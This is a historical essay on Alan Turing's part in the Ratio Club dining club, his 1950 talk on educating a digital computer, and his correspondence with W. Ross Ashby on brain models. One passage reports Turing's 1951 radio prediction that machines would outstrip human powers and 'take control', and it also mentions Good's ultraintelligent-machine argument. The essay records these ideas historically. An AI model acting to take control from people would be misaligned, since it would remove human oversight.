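# Alan Turing at the Ratio Club and the Debate over Thinking Machines, 1946–1954

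## How Turing joined the Ratio Club and what the records show

The Ratio Club was a private dining club in London where brain scientists, engineers and mathematicians argued about brains and machines. It met regularly from 1949 to 1955 and held a last reunion in 1958. Alan Turing (1912–1954) joined soon after the first meeting. He was an English mathematician who had laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer in 1936 and broken German ciphers during the war. He gave the members an introductory talk, then one on teaching a digital computer and one on how living things get their shape. Nobody took minutes, so historians work out his part in the club from notices, letters, a notebook, a photograph and what a few members remembered fifty years later.

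The club's subject was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. Many people in Britain saw feedback as the field's central idea. In feedback, a system senses the effect of its own action and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does with room temperature and as a nervous system might do with the position of a hand.

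The argument involved both digital and analogue machines. A digital computer follows stored instructions, working in separate steps on discrete symbols. An analogue machine represents the quantities under study with continuously varying ones, such as voltages. An analogue gun-aiming device might represent an aircraft's speed as a voltage that rises and falls with it, while a digital computer would store the speed as digits and do arithmetic on them.

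Turing's own contribution was the universal machine, which can imitate any other machine of its class, given a description of it. The universal machine works through the description as a series of symbols, doing at each step what the other machine would have done. A digital computer with enough memory comes close to this in practice, and new instructions can change its behaviour without any change to the hardware. It was natural to ask whether such a computer could imitate a brain, or whether the brain worked on some other principle. In *The Ratio Club*, a history that draws on archives and interviews with surviving members, Husbands and Holland (2008) count the choice between digital and analogue models of the brain among the themes that dominated the meetings.

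### Bates's dining club

John Bates was a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in Queen Square, London. In July 1949 he discussed cybernetics with colleagues at a Cambridge symposium on animal behaviour, and he wanted to continue those discussions after returning home. On 27 July he wrote to Grey Walter, a Bristol brain researcher who was building small wheeled robots, and proposed a club with closed membership. Meetings would have a simple meal at about five shillings a head, easy chairs, a blackboard, and a speaker who had prepared very little. Bates said he knew about fifteen people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared".

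This was partly national pride, but it was also partly justified. During the war the armed services had put many British biologists to work on radar and gunnery, where they learned about feedback and about picking signals out of noise. Bates himself had studied how gunners track a target. In a draft article of 1952 he explained that such people felt they owed nothing in particular to Wiener, who had first collected the ideas in one book. They felt they owed more to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who had argued in 1943 that the mind is a kind of machine for building small models of the world, and who died in a traffic accident in 1945. Bates's notes for the opening meeting include the words "No Craik", which he underlined three times.

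The club had seventeen members when it first met, on 14 September 1949, in a basement room at the hospital. Besides Bates and Walter, they included the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, the physicist Donald MacKay, the engineers Albert Uttley and John Westcott, and Horace Barlow, then a doctoral student of physiology at Cambridge. Membership eventually reached twenty-one. Most members worked on the brain or the nerves, and the club usually discussed engineering and mathematics for what they might reveal about those subjects. The name came from Uttley, who had looked up the Latin *ratio* and found that it meant both computation and the faculty of reasoning.

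Bates allowed no professors in the club, and members who became professors were supposed to resign. At the first meeting he asked members not to impose direction or throw their weight about. The rule had a practical purpose, since a senior man in the profession could advance or ruin a career. When Ashby later wanted to admit J. Z. Young, who held the chair of anatomy at University College London, Donald Sholl protested to Bates. Young was Sholl's head of department, and Sholl valued the club as a place where he did not have to be on his guard.

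### A mathematician from Manchester

Warren McCulloch, an American pioneer of the mathematical study of nerve networks, was the guest speaker on the first evening. He disappointed nearly everyone, but the members still wanted the club to continue. Before the meeting ended, John Pringle, a Cambridge zoologist, repeated a suggestion he had made to Bates in August, that the club needed a mathematician "to keep everyone in check and stop the discussion becoming too vague". He and Thomas Gold, who worked on the physics of hearing in the same zoology department, proposed Turing, and everyone agreed.

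Several of them knew him already. Pringle and Turing had been contemporaries at Cambridge, Uttley had come across him through early work on computing, and Ashby had exchanged letters with him in 1946. Wiener wrote in his book that he had discussed the fundamental ideas of cybernetics with "Mr. Turing" on a visit to England in 1947. Turing may have been outside Bates's circle of friends, from which most of the first members came. In his opening remarks that evening, Bates had noted that the club had no northerners, and Turing worked at Manchester University.

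Bates wrote to Turing on 22 September. Turing replied on 9 October that he was "honoured" but "unlikely to be able to attend many meetings", according to *Alan Turing and the Ratio Club* (2012), by the Wellcome Library, which keeps Bates's papers. Travel was difficult even for members who lived closer than Turing. Philip Woodward, a second mathematician who joined shortly after him, had to use some of his annual leave to come from Malvern, and Walter struggled to afford the fare from Bristol. By the end of 1951, at least half the members had missed each of the last three meetings. Most of those absent were from outside London, and Bates called a special discussion about what to do. The members agreed to hold six or seven meetings a year, two of them outside London, and to start earlier to make room for two papers.

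Turing was a Reader at Manchester, according to Gresham College's *Alan Turing*. That rank was just below professor, so he was within Bates's rule. Max Newman, the professor of mathematics, had recruited him in 1948, the year the university's engineers first ran a stored-program computer. The plan was to use the machine for research in mathematical logic. Swinton (2024) argues in *Prepare Problems for the Brain to Solve* that the plan soon came to very little. Newman did no active research on the computer, the engineers took control of it, and the mathematical effort went into numerical calculation, which left Turing "intellectually, entirely on his own". Swinton partly blames Turing, who shared his office with two able young mathematicians, Audrey Bates and Cicely Popplewell, and might have built a group around them had he taken women seriously as colleagues.

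"Entirely" is probably too strong, judging by Swinton's own research. In *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, a post on his website Alan Turing's Manchester, he describes a seminar on mind and the computing machine that the philosopher Dorothy Emmet organised in Manchester in October 1949, the same month in which Turing replied to Bates. Turing later joined an evening of argument with Newman, the engineer F. C. Williams, the scholar Michael Polanyi, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and J. Z. Young, whom Sholl wanted to keep out of the club. The evidence for that evening is a note that one of the guests sent to McCulloch. So Turing had people to argue with about thinking machines, some of them in the Ratio Club's circle, but no one to do the research with. That may have made the club more attractive to him, but this is a guess, and in his letter of acceptance he promised only occasional visits.

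### His known appearances

Husbands and Holland compiled a list of thirty-eight meetings from the surviving notices, members' papers and a list that Bates drew up in the 1980s. Their list names Turing as a speaker at three meetings, and a photograph shows him at a fourth.

| Date | Turing's part | Other evidence reported by Husbands and Holland |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 1950 | Introductory talk | None on what he said |
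| 7 December 1950 | Talk, "Educating a Digital Computer" | Letters by Bates and by a guest, Jack Good, two days later |
| 8 February 1952 | Talk, "The Chemical Origin of Biological Form" | Bates's memo of December 1951, noting that Turing had offered a talk on the subject |
| 2–3 May 1952 | Present at a special meeting in Cambridge | Group photograph outside Peterhouse, a Cambridge college |

The April date is the least certain. Every member gave an introductory talk in the club's first months, and Bates set the order with a table of random numbers. Some evenings overran and some speakers could not come, so Husbands and Holland acknowledge that the actual order may have differed slightly from the planned one. Westcott, who was due to speak on the same evening as Turing, kept a notebook at the meetings. Husbands and Holland use it to summarise most of the introductory talks, but they do not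 summarise Turing's.

In February 1952, Turing travelled to London for a club meeting the day after police arrested him for gross indecency, the offence under which the law then punished sex between men, as Swinton notes in *Morphogenesis on trial*. By then he was spending much of his working time on biology. According to *Turing's Biomathematics*, an appendix to Swinton's book on the Manchester years, he first had the chance to use the new Ferranti Mark I computer at the beginning of September 1951 and submitted his paper on biological form on 9 November.

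Pringle organised the Cambridge meeting, and MacKay arranged the photograph. Turing is in the front row, with Barlow, Rushton and others. The programme began with drinks and dinner on the Friday, continued with a session on the origin of life, and ended with laboratory visits on the Saturday. We cannot tell from the photograph how much of the meeting Turing stayed for.

Four is therefore a minimum, and Turing may well have attended other meetings without giving a talk. Two hints suggest he did. In a 2002 interview, Barlow remembered him among the members intrigued by the possible role of random processes in the nervous system. The other hint is a letter written shortly after Turing died on 7 June 1954. The club met ten days after his death, and that night, at the members' request, Bates drafted a letter to Turing's mother, Sara. "Alan used to come to our meetings when he could," he wrote,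 adding that whenever Turing spoke "he added something original", with "much humour and authority", and that the members felt "great personal loss".

The letter's praise may be exaggerated because it was written to Turing's bereaved mother. The remark that he attended "when he could" is more reliable, since it agrees with what Turing had told Bates in 1949, and Bates, who ran the club and sent out its notices, was in a position to know. Sara Turing replied on 7 July, so some version of the letter must have reached her.

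### What survives

Most of the evidence comes from a box file that Bates kept for a history of the club, which he never wrote. *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of John A. V. Bates* (Powell and Harper, 1995) describes its contents file by file: notices of meetings, letters about membership and topics, Bates's later notes, and an envelope of papers that had belonged to MacKay. According to the catalogue, very little of Bates's separate correspondence with individual members concerns the meetings directly.

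Their index of correspondents lists Turing in four of the club's files. Two hold the invitation of September 1949 and his reply. The third, judging by its place in the sequence, covers March and April 1952, when the members were arranging the Cambridge meeting he attended. The fourth is for 1954, the year he died. The index does not list him in the files for December 1950 or February 1952, the months of his two main talks. Bates also took notes on a few meetings in his working notebooks. Those that Powell and Harper date are from November and December 1951 and the 1958 reunion, and Turing did not speak at any of these meetings. They leave one set undated, in a notebook with a 1950–1951 bus timetable on its first page.

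Letters written after the club's May 1952 meeting in Cambridge mention a tape recording of the session on the origin of life, but nobody had found it when Husbands and Holland wrote. The club's American counterpart, a series of conferences funded by the Macy Foundation, published its discussions almost word for word. Holland and Husbands (2011) contrast the two in *The Origins of British Cybernetics* and call the Ratio Club "poorly documented".

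The sources differ on some basic facts. Powell and Harper give a maximum of fifteen members, which matches their list of founders but conflicts with the twenty-one names in Husbands and Holland. Powell and Harper's list leaves out the physicist Victor Little and the psychiatrist Eliot Slater. MacKay's envelope contains papers about a meeting on 19 January 1956 that is missing from Husbands and Holland's list, which they acknowledge may omit a very small number of meetings. The 1956 meeting is too late to affect the account of Turing's involvement, but an earlier omission could.

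The interviews with surviving members give a sense of the club's atmosphere, but their details should be treated with caution. Husbands and Holland spoke to the members from 2001 onwards, and Husbands published one conversation in full as *An interview with Horace Barlow* (2008). Half the survivors remembered pronouncing the club's name in the Latin way, "rat-ee-oh", and said it had always been so, while the other half remembered the ordinary English word. Since they disagreed even about the name, their recollections of who said what about random nerve connections in 1950 can only be used as leads to check against other records.

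### How much the club mattered

Historians also differ over the club's importance. Husbands and Holland describe it as a hub of British cybernetics, and its members as the most powerful and influential group in the field in Britain. Margaret Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, calls it the nucleus of a British tradition that began independently of the American one. Colin Williams disagrees in his Oxford thesis, *A serendipity of mavericks* (2024). He accepts that the club was the most visible part of British cybernetics and had well-known members such as Turing, but he writes that it was "neither the totality of British cybernetics nor its most significant dimension". He says the few historians of the subject have concentrated on the club at the expense of the rest.

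The later success of the club's members, who won chairs, prizes and seven fellowships of the Royal Society, is part of the case for its influence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Bates chose people for their ability and many would have succeeded without the club. Testimony about the club's influence on particular work is stronger evidence. Barlow told Husbands and Holland that much of his later work on vision came out of those evenings. They quote nothing similar from Turing, who had been dead for twenty-six years when Pringle suggested, in January 1981, that someone should write the club's history.

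## Turing's talk on educating a digital computer, December 1950

Turing spoke to the Ratio Club on "Educating a Digital Computer" on 7 December 1950. No text of the talk or summary by anyone who heard it has come to light. Husbands and Holland write that he covered the subject of a paper he had published that October. In their account, he argued for machines that would learn during their lifetimes and improve over generations through a form of artificial evolution. But they introduce this with the words "As the title suggests", and the only contemporary document they cite there is a letter about how well the evening went. Their description therefore looks like an inference from the title and the paper. Westcott's notebook covers the period, but they quote nothing from it about this talk.

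The inference is reasonable because Turing wrote about educating machines at least three times between 1948 and about 1951, and his main ideas changed little. He began with "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, where he had earlier designed a computer. The laboratory did not publish it, and it reached print only in the late 1960s, so most of the club had probably never seen it. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind* two months before the talk, gives the fullest account, and its last section is about learning machines. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) covered some of the same ideas for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester.

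All three works include a teacher who gives signals of pleasure and pain, a random element, and a comparison with raising a child, so these are the ideas Turing most probably presented to the club. It is less certain that he presented ideas he wrote down only once.

### The imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with the question of whether machines can think. Turing considered it too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a test, the imitation game. A questioner sends typed questions to two hidden players, a person and a machine, and decides from their answers which is which. The machine may do anything to mislead the questioner, such as pausing over a sum and then getting it wrong. Turing allowed only digital computers to play. He thought this was only a slight restriction, because a digital computer with enough speed and storage could imitate any other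 machine that moves between definite states.

He also predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The computer would have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, roughly six thousand times the Manchester computer's capacity of about 165,000. He expected the main difficulty to be writing the program, not providing the storage or speed. Ten million digits would be practicable even with the techniques of 1950, and he thought the components of existing machines were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

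We don't know whether Turing described the game at the club. His title suggests that he spent most of the talk on the programming problem, which he proposed to solve by educating the machine.

### Why teach a machine?

Turing estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He did not show the multiplication, but sixty people working 330 days a year for fifty years would write 990 million digits, about the storage he thought the game would need. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

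Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's. He saw an adult mind as the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, a programmer might be able to write something like it in a reasonable time, and a teacher could then educate it. He assumed as a first approximation that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

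Turing's argument depends mostly on this assumption about the child's brain, which he offered as a hope. If an infant's brain already contains a great deal of mechanism, the machine would still need the sixty programmers. Turing opened the section by admitting that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he described two of its analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief".

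### How the lessons would work

The simplest lessons use reward and punishment. Turing defined both by their effects, so the machine does not need to feel anything. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely to do so.

Turing saw that teaching by reward and punishment alone would be very slow, because the teacher can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, with a blow for every wrong guess. It takes about five yes-or-no answers to identify a letter, so the child would need thousands of answers to learn the whole poem.

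He therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. The machine would first learn to obey the language by reward and punishment, and would then need far fewer rewards and punishments. In one version of the scheme, the programmer builds in a system of logic, and the store holds propositions labelled by status, such as conjecture, proved theorem or well-established fact. If the teacher tells the machine to do its homework, the machine records as a fact that the teacher has said this. It already holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the order itself as well established, and it is built to carry out any order with that status.

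Some orders would tell the machine how to reason. The rules of logic permit a great many moves at each step in a proof, and Turing thought that the choice among them separated a brilliant reasoner from a poor one. The teacher could advise the machine on these choices, such as not to use a slow method when a faster one is known to work, and the machine might come to produce some advice of its own.

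A machine with this much built-in logic is not much like an empty notebook. Turing noticed this but did not resolve it, remarking that opinions might differ about how complex the child machine should be. He was less worried about its body. It would have no legs, so it could not be sent to fill the coal scuttle, and it might have no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as evidence that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can somehow communicate in both directions.

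Turing also thought it wise to include a random element. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and a machine can search either systematically or at random. He illustrated this with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The example does not help him much, because a systematic search starting from 51 reaches the only answer, 81, on its thirty-first attempt. Random guessing takes 149 attempts on average if the machine keeps no record of its failures. But he wanted randomness for problems with a great many good solutions, where a systematic search could spend a long time in a stretch that contains none. He believed learning and evolution were both problems of this kind. Ashby's homeostat, which several members knew well, also relied on random trials.

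Turing proposed improving the child machine through a process modelled on evolution. Nobody could expect to design a good one at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. In his comparison, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be quicker than natural evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to cure it. In this respect, the experimenter works like an engineer or an animal breeder.

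### The P-type machine

By December 1950 Turing had already tried to educate a machine, though probably only on paper. In the 1948 report he described a P-type machine, the P presumably standing for pleasure and pain. It works from a table of what to do in each situation it can be in, but many of the entries are blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it tentatively fills it in with a random choice and acts on it. A pain signal cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent.

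Suppose a teacher wants such a machine to answer 0 to a red light and 1 to a green one, and that both entries start out blank. The lesson might go like this:

| Light shown | Machine's answer | Teacher's signal | Entry for red afterwards | Entry for green afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, at random | Pain | Blank | Blank |
| Red | 0, at random | None | 0, tentative | Blank |
| Green | 1, at random | Pleasure | 0, permanent | 1, permanent |

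The machine now gives the right answers every time. But the signals are crude. If the machine had chosen 0 for green and the teacher had responded with pain, it would have lost its correct answer for red as well. Pleasure given too early may make a mistake permanent. In the *Mind* paper, the signals only change how likely the machine is to repeat an action.

Turing worked through a much larger example by hand and turned a P-type machine with added memory into a universal machine, but he was not very pleased with his method. He had applied the pain signal continuously for thousands of steps while he worked out the machine's internal structure from its behaviour, then used that knowledge to train it. He admitted in the report that this was not much like teaching a child. He had tried methods closer to ordinary education but found them too laborious without an electronic computer.

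In the *Mind* paper, Turing gave his own teaching experiments one sentence. He wrote that he had taught one child machine a little, but that his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. Jack Copeland, a philosopher who edited Turing's papers, suggests in his introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that this refers to the paper machine of 1948. If Copeland is right, Turing may have had no new teaching results to show the club, although he had been working beside a computer for two years. He did report running a small program on the Manchester machine that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out its rule from the replies. The program did not learn, but it supported his point that a teacher will often have little idea of what is going on inside the pupil.

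In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing made this ignorance a rule. The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and must know nothing detailed about the machine's inner workings. A mechanic keeps the machine running but may not teach it. The machine keeps an index of its experiences. When it has to choose, it looks up what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad. Turing's 1948 method would have broken the rule, since he had acted as both schoolmaster and mechanic. He may have devised this stricter arrangement before he spoke to the club, as a result of the discussion there, or for unrelated reasons.

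### The discussion and Jack Good

Two days after the talk, Bates described the evening in a letter to Grey Walter, who had presumably missed it. Husbands and Holland cite the letter as evidence that Turing was on top form and that his talk led to a long and brilliant discussion. Bates was writing privately to a friend and had been blunt to him about McCulloch's talk the year before, so the praise was probably sincere. It also fits the recollection of Turing's friend Robin Gandy that Turing wrote the *Mind* paper quickly and as propaganda, and read parts of it aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

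I. J. (Jack) Good wrote to Bates on the same day that Bates wrote to Walter. Good was a statistician who had worked under Turing on German ciphers at Bletchley Park and now worked for British Intelligence. Bates had met him at a London symposium on information theory that September and brought him to the club as a guest. Good said how much he had enjoyed the evening, apologised for having been too vociferous, and asked whether there would be "any serious objection" to his becoming a member.

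Bates answered on 13 December that the club had no formal procedures and that new members joined by invitation. He himself thought Good would be "a great asset", and hoped Good would come to some meetings as his guest so that the other members might come to agree. They did, and Good became the twenty-first and last member. Husbands and Holland do not date his admission, but Powell and Harper index him as a correspondent in each of the club's files from April 1951 to February 1952, which suggests that he was a regular by spring 1951.

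Neither letter, as Husbands and Holland report them, shows who objected to what. Good was vociferous, but he might have been arguing with Turing or defending him, as an old colleague, against the biologists. MacKay, who doubted that the brain was a digital computer, had obvious grounds for disagreement, but no record shows that he took part in the discussion. Powell and Harper's file for the second half of 1950 also contains correspondence with Sholl, Woodward and an A. M. Andrew, but the file covers four meetings, and their catalogue does not show which letters concern this one.

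The members' known interests give some idea of what they might have asked. In May 1950 Ashby had circulated a list of twenty-eight topics for discussion. One was how far machines had succeeded in imitating the conditioned reflex, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs, and which of its features nobody had yet reproduced. Another was how to design a machine that has to work out its own formulae for prediction. Both questions bear directly on a machine taught by pleasure and pain. Walter took up the first in a talk on adaptive behaviour at the next meeting, in February 1951. But the list shows what interested Ashby in May, and can't establish what people said in December.

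In his radio talk Turing said that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he said, we would have to "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would supplant its people. The programme's regular panel members included Max Newman and Michael Polanyi, with whom Turing had already argued about thinking machines in Manchester.

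No known record shows that Turing put this idea to the Ratio Club. He could have done so, since he had already listed Butler's chapters on the machines in the bibliography of the *Mind* paper before December 1950. In 1965 Good published a paper arguing that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and would be the last invention that people need ever make. No surviving letter connects that paper with this evening.

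### Did the club influence the *Mind* paper?

The December discussion came too late to affect a paper published in October. If the club influenced the paper, it must have done so at earlier meetings. The only earlier meeting where we can place Turing with any confidence is the one on 21 April 1950, when he was due to give his introductory talk.

What Turing said is unknown, but he is unlikely to have said much. Bates had told members that they could take no more than 25 minutes each on average, and that their talks should be an aperitif before fuller talks at later meetings. Powell and Harper's catalogue also appears to link the April meeting with a discussion of the club's future, which would have left less time for the speakers. Turing may have tried out the imitation game that night, but he could equally have talked about codes, computers or the growth of plants.

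The paper's main ideas are older than the club, which first met in September 1949. The 1948 report already compares an untrained machine to an infant's brain and describes training by pleasure and pain. As Copeland points out, its closing paragraphs also contain a limited form of the imitation game, in which the questioner plays chess against a hidden opponent.

Turing's bibliography does not support the case for the club's influence either, since he is the only member it lists. The others he cites include the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had taken part in the Manchester arguments, and Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had written about calculating machines. Turing replied to both in the paper. Members of a private dining club might have influenced him without being cited, and his typescript is lost, so nobody can check whether he revised it after a meeting.

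The best candidate for a connection between the paper and the club is extra-sensory perception, the subject of the last of the nine objections that Turing answers. He thought the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" and worried that a questioner might use telepathy to identify the machine, so he proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". In his list of May 1950, Ashby asked whether members could agree on a conclusion about extra-sensory perception, and Bates gave a talk on telepathy in July 1951. So the club was interested in the subject at about the same time. But psychical research had a wide following among British scientists and philosophers in those years, and Turing could easily have picked up the subject elsewhere.

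## Turing and Ashby on how to model a brain

Turing and Ashby began corresponding about brain models in 1946, three years before the club was founded. Ashby wrote to the National Physical Laboratory to ask whether the computer Turing was designing there, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), would be suitable for modelling brain-like mechanisms. The director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, passed the letter to Turing, who replied on 20 November. According to ashby.info, the website of Ashby's archive, this was the first contact between the two men.

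Turing told Ashby that he was less interested in the computer's practical uses than in "producing models of the action of the brain". The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for the laboratory's file, *A.C.E. Miscellaneous*, describes this as what he "really wanted to do with the ACE". He may have stressed this interest because he was writing to a psychiatrist, but his 1948 report for the laboratory suggests that he meant it.

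Ashby thought that a brain could start with random connections and organise itself by trial and error. He had told Craik in 1944 that experience would make such a brain's behaviour "self-preservative rather than self-destructive". Turing saw no difficulty in programming something like this. Hajo Greif's *The Action of the Brain* (2018), which compares the two men's work, quotes Turing's remark that the ACE could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". Turing had been hoping to make it do this, and he advised Ashby to experiment on the ACE "instead of building a special machine" and offered to help.

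His reason was that the ACE would be, for all reasonable purposes, a universal machine, so with suitable instructions it could model Ashby's mechanism. Turing's *Mind* paper gives a simple example. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. Two tables describe this machine completely. One has six entries, giving the next position for each present position and lever setting, and the other shows whether the lamp is on in each position. A computer that stores these tables can look up each step and work out whether the lamp would be lit, and the same computer can imitate a different machine if it is given different tables.

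A brain-like mechanism may change smoothly rather than jump between separate states. Turing acknowledged that "everything really moves continuously" and treated separate states as a convenient fiction. A program simulating a mechanism with smoothly changing currents would have to calculate the changes in small steps, with a small error at each one.

A more practical problem with Turing's advice was that the ACE did not exist, so Ashby would have had nothing to experiment on. Turing left the project after the laboratory's management failed to get the machine built properly, and a pilot version was not finished until mid-1950. Husbands and Holland report that Ashby's notebooks show he was still considering using the ACE in 1948 and had convinced himself that it could do the job. But that year he finished a special machine of his own, the homeostat, a few months before the Manchester Mark 1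 computer was ready.

### How the homeostat worked

Ashby built the homeostat to demonstrate his theory of how animals adapt. An animal survives only while certain quantities, such as its body temperature and blood pressure, stay within limits. Ashby called these essential variables. He wanted to show that a machine could keep its own essential variables within limits even after a disturbance that its builder had not prepared for.

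The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit's variable was the angle of its magnet from the central position. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to this angle, and the total current reaching a unit turned its magnet. This created ordinary feedback, since each magnet's movement affected the others, whose movements affected it in turn.

Feedback can steady a system or make it run away, depending on the connections. Suppose a deviation of 1 comes back around a loop as 1.1. On the second circuit it becomes 1.21, and by the eighth it has passed 2. If it comes back as 0.7, it soon dies away. On the homeostat, the settings of switches and variable resistors determined which happened.

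A further feedback mechanism acted on the settings themselves. When a magnet swung beyond its limits, a switching circuit changed the settings to new values, chosen more or less at random, and kept changing them until all four magnets stayed within limits. The machine then kept those settings. Ashby demonstrated this by reversing one of the switches by hand, which made the magnets unstable, and letting the audience watch the machine find a new stable arrangement.

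William Hick, a Cambridge psychologist who later joined the club, wrote to Ashby in 1947 that he was "not entirely happy" with the claim that a long enough series of random changes would eventually produce stability. Ashby admitted that he had no rigorous proof but had little doubt that it was true "in a rough and ready, practical way". The homeostat showed that it could be true for four units, but not how long the search would take in a brain. If one setting in ten is stable, a random search takes ten trials on average, but if one in a billion is stable, it takes a billion.

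A digital computer could run the same search with a short program:

1. Store four numbers for the magnets' positions and twelve for the connections between units.
2. Calculate where the magnets will be a moment later, and store the new positions in place of the old ones.
3. If any magnet is beyond its limits, replace the connection numbers with new random ones.
4. Return to step 2.

The *Mind* paper describes the kinds of instruction the program would need. Some are obeyed only if a stored number meets a condition, and others make the machine throw a die, or do the electronic equivalent, and store the result. Turing added that the digits of π would work nearly as well, since an observer could not normally tell the difference. The program would also have made it easy to try forty units instead of four, which would have helped with Hick's question.

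### Ashby writes again

Ashby later wrote to Turing that he had built his machine. He compared it with the ACE, which he thought could imitate it, according to the summary of the letter on Archives Hub, an online catalogue of British archives. So he accepted Turing's theoretical point, although he had ignored Turing's advice. He also praised parts of Wiener's *Cybernetics* and asked whether Turing would be at a meeting on control mechanisms in Bristol on 7 May.

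The catalogue gives no year for Ashby's letter, but it was almost certainly 1949. Wiener's book came out in 1948, a few months before the club's first meeting. By May 1950 both men belonged to the club, so Ashby would hardly have needed to remind Turing, as he does in this letter, that they had met in November 1946. If "met" means in person, they must have seen each other within a few weeks of Turing's first letter. Turing replied that he was not sure he could get to Bristol and that he had not yet read Wiener, who had discussed cybernetics with him two years earlier. The summary of his reply contains nothing about the homeostat.

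Turing repeated his advice against building special machines in 1950, at a London symposium where Eliot Slater, a psychiatrist in the club, presented statistics on chess. The debate appears in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, by MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing, among others. Turing thought a machine built only to play chess would be too much trouble. Programming a computer would be more rewarding, "but not everyone has a computer", so he recommended "paper machines", sets of rules that a person follows with a board and pencil. He still wanted people to experiment, and said they would learn more by making chess machines than by talking about them.

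Turing seems to have kept up with Ashby's work. The Turing Archive's *AMT/B/34* is an envelope of five Ashby offprints, dated from 1945 to 1952, including his 1948 article "Design for a Brain". They came to the archive through the executor of Robin Gandy, who had been one of Turing's executors, so they probably belonged to Turing, though some could have been Gandy's. Ashby eventually used a computer for this kind of problem, and in 1970 he and a colleague, Gardner, published a computational study of the stability of large connected systems.

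### A program or a device

Greif thought the disagreement was about more than convenience. Turing wanted a formal description of how a system, such as a brain or a growing plant, behaves. Any suitable machine could then work through the description, whatever the machine was made of. Ashby also used mathematics, but as a tool for a general science of organisms and other adaptive systems. He wanted a physical device in which he could measure a disturbance and its correction and match them with those in an animal.

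Turing usually considered a learning system on its own, with a few channels for input and output and most of the input supplied by the experimenter. Ashby was interested in how an organism copes with a changing environment, so he made the environment part of the model. Greif concludes that the best evidence for a model like Ashby's is that it works in real, variable surroundings, which is a reason to build it.

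This fits Ashby's aims better than it fits the homeostat, which did not explore anything. Some of its four units could represent an animal and the others the animal's environment, but they all sat on the same bench and followed the same electrical laws. The real surroundings affected the machine mainly when somebody reversed a switch. A program could have included all of this, as Ashby himself told Turing.

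Grey Walter's tortoises were arguably better examples of models that needed a real environment. Walter built the first two of these three-wheeled robots between Easter 1948 and Christmas 1949, partly from war-surplus components and old alarm clocks. Boden describes their simple rules in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*. In the dark, the driving motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the robot wandered about looking for light. In moderate light the steering stopped and it drove forward at full speed, and in strong light it began to turn away. A touch on its shell made it back off. In front of a mirror, the robot moved towards the reflection of its own lamp, bumped into the glass, retreated, and came back again. Walter said that in an animal this might be taken for a degree of self-awareness. A computer could easily have imitated the tortoise's two artificial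 nerve cells, but the programmer would also have had to describe the room, the lamp and the mirror. A programmer who didn't think to include a mirror would not have discovered how the robot behaved in front of one.

Turing's method has a similar weakness when the thing to be modelled is poorly understood. Because a computer is universal, it can imitate a machine once somebody has described it, but in 1946 nobody had such a description of the brain. Ashby also had to guess at the brain's mechanism when he built his device.

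### Symbolic AI or cybernetics?

Greif argues that neither Turing nor Ashby fits neatly into the tradition associated with him. A common version of the history places Turing at the head of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and Ashby at the head of a rival tradition, cybernetics, which deals with feedback and adaptive devices. But Turing's formal methods led him to biological subjects, including the growth of living forms, and in 1948 he described "unorganised machines", networks of simple neuron-like units that start without any particular plan and acquire one through training. Ashby's supposedly physical approach centred on a mathematical theory of stability.

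These networks show how close the two men's interests were. Ashby later worked for years on DAMS, a machine made of randomly connected components, to explore whether parts of the brain might be wired at random. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) point out in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* that Ashby and the other British pioneers of the subject did not mention Turing's networks in print. They attribute this to Turing's lukewarm interest in publishing. Turing had plenty of chances to tell Ashby about the networks in person, but no record shows that he did.

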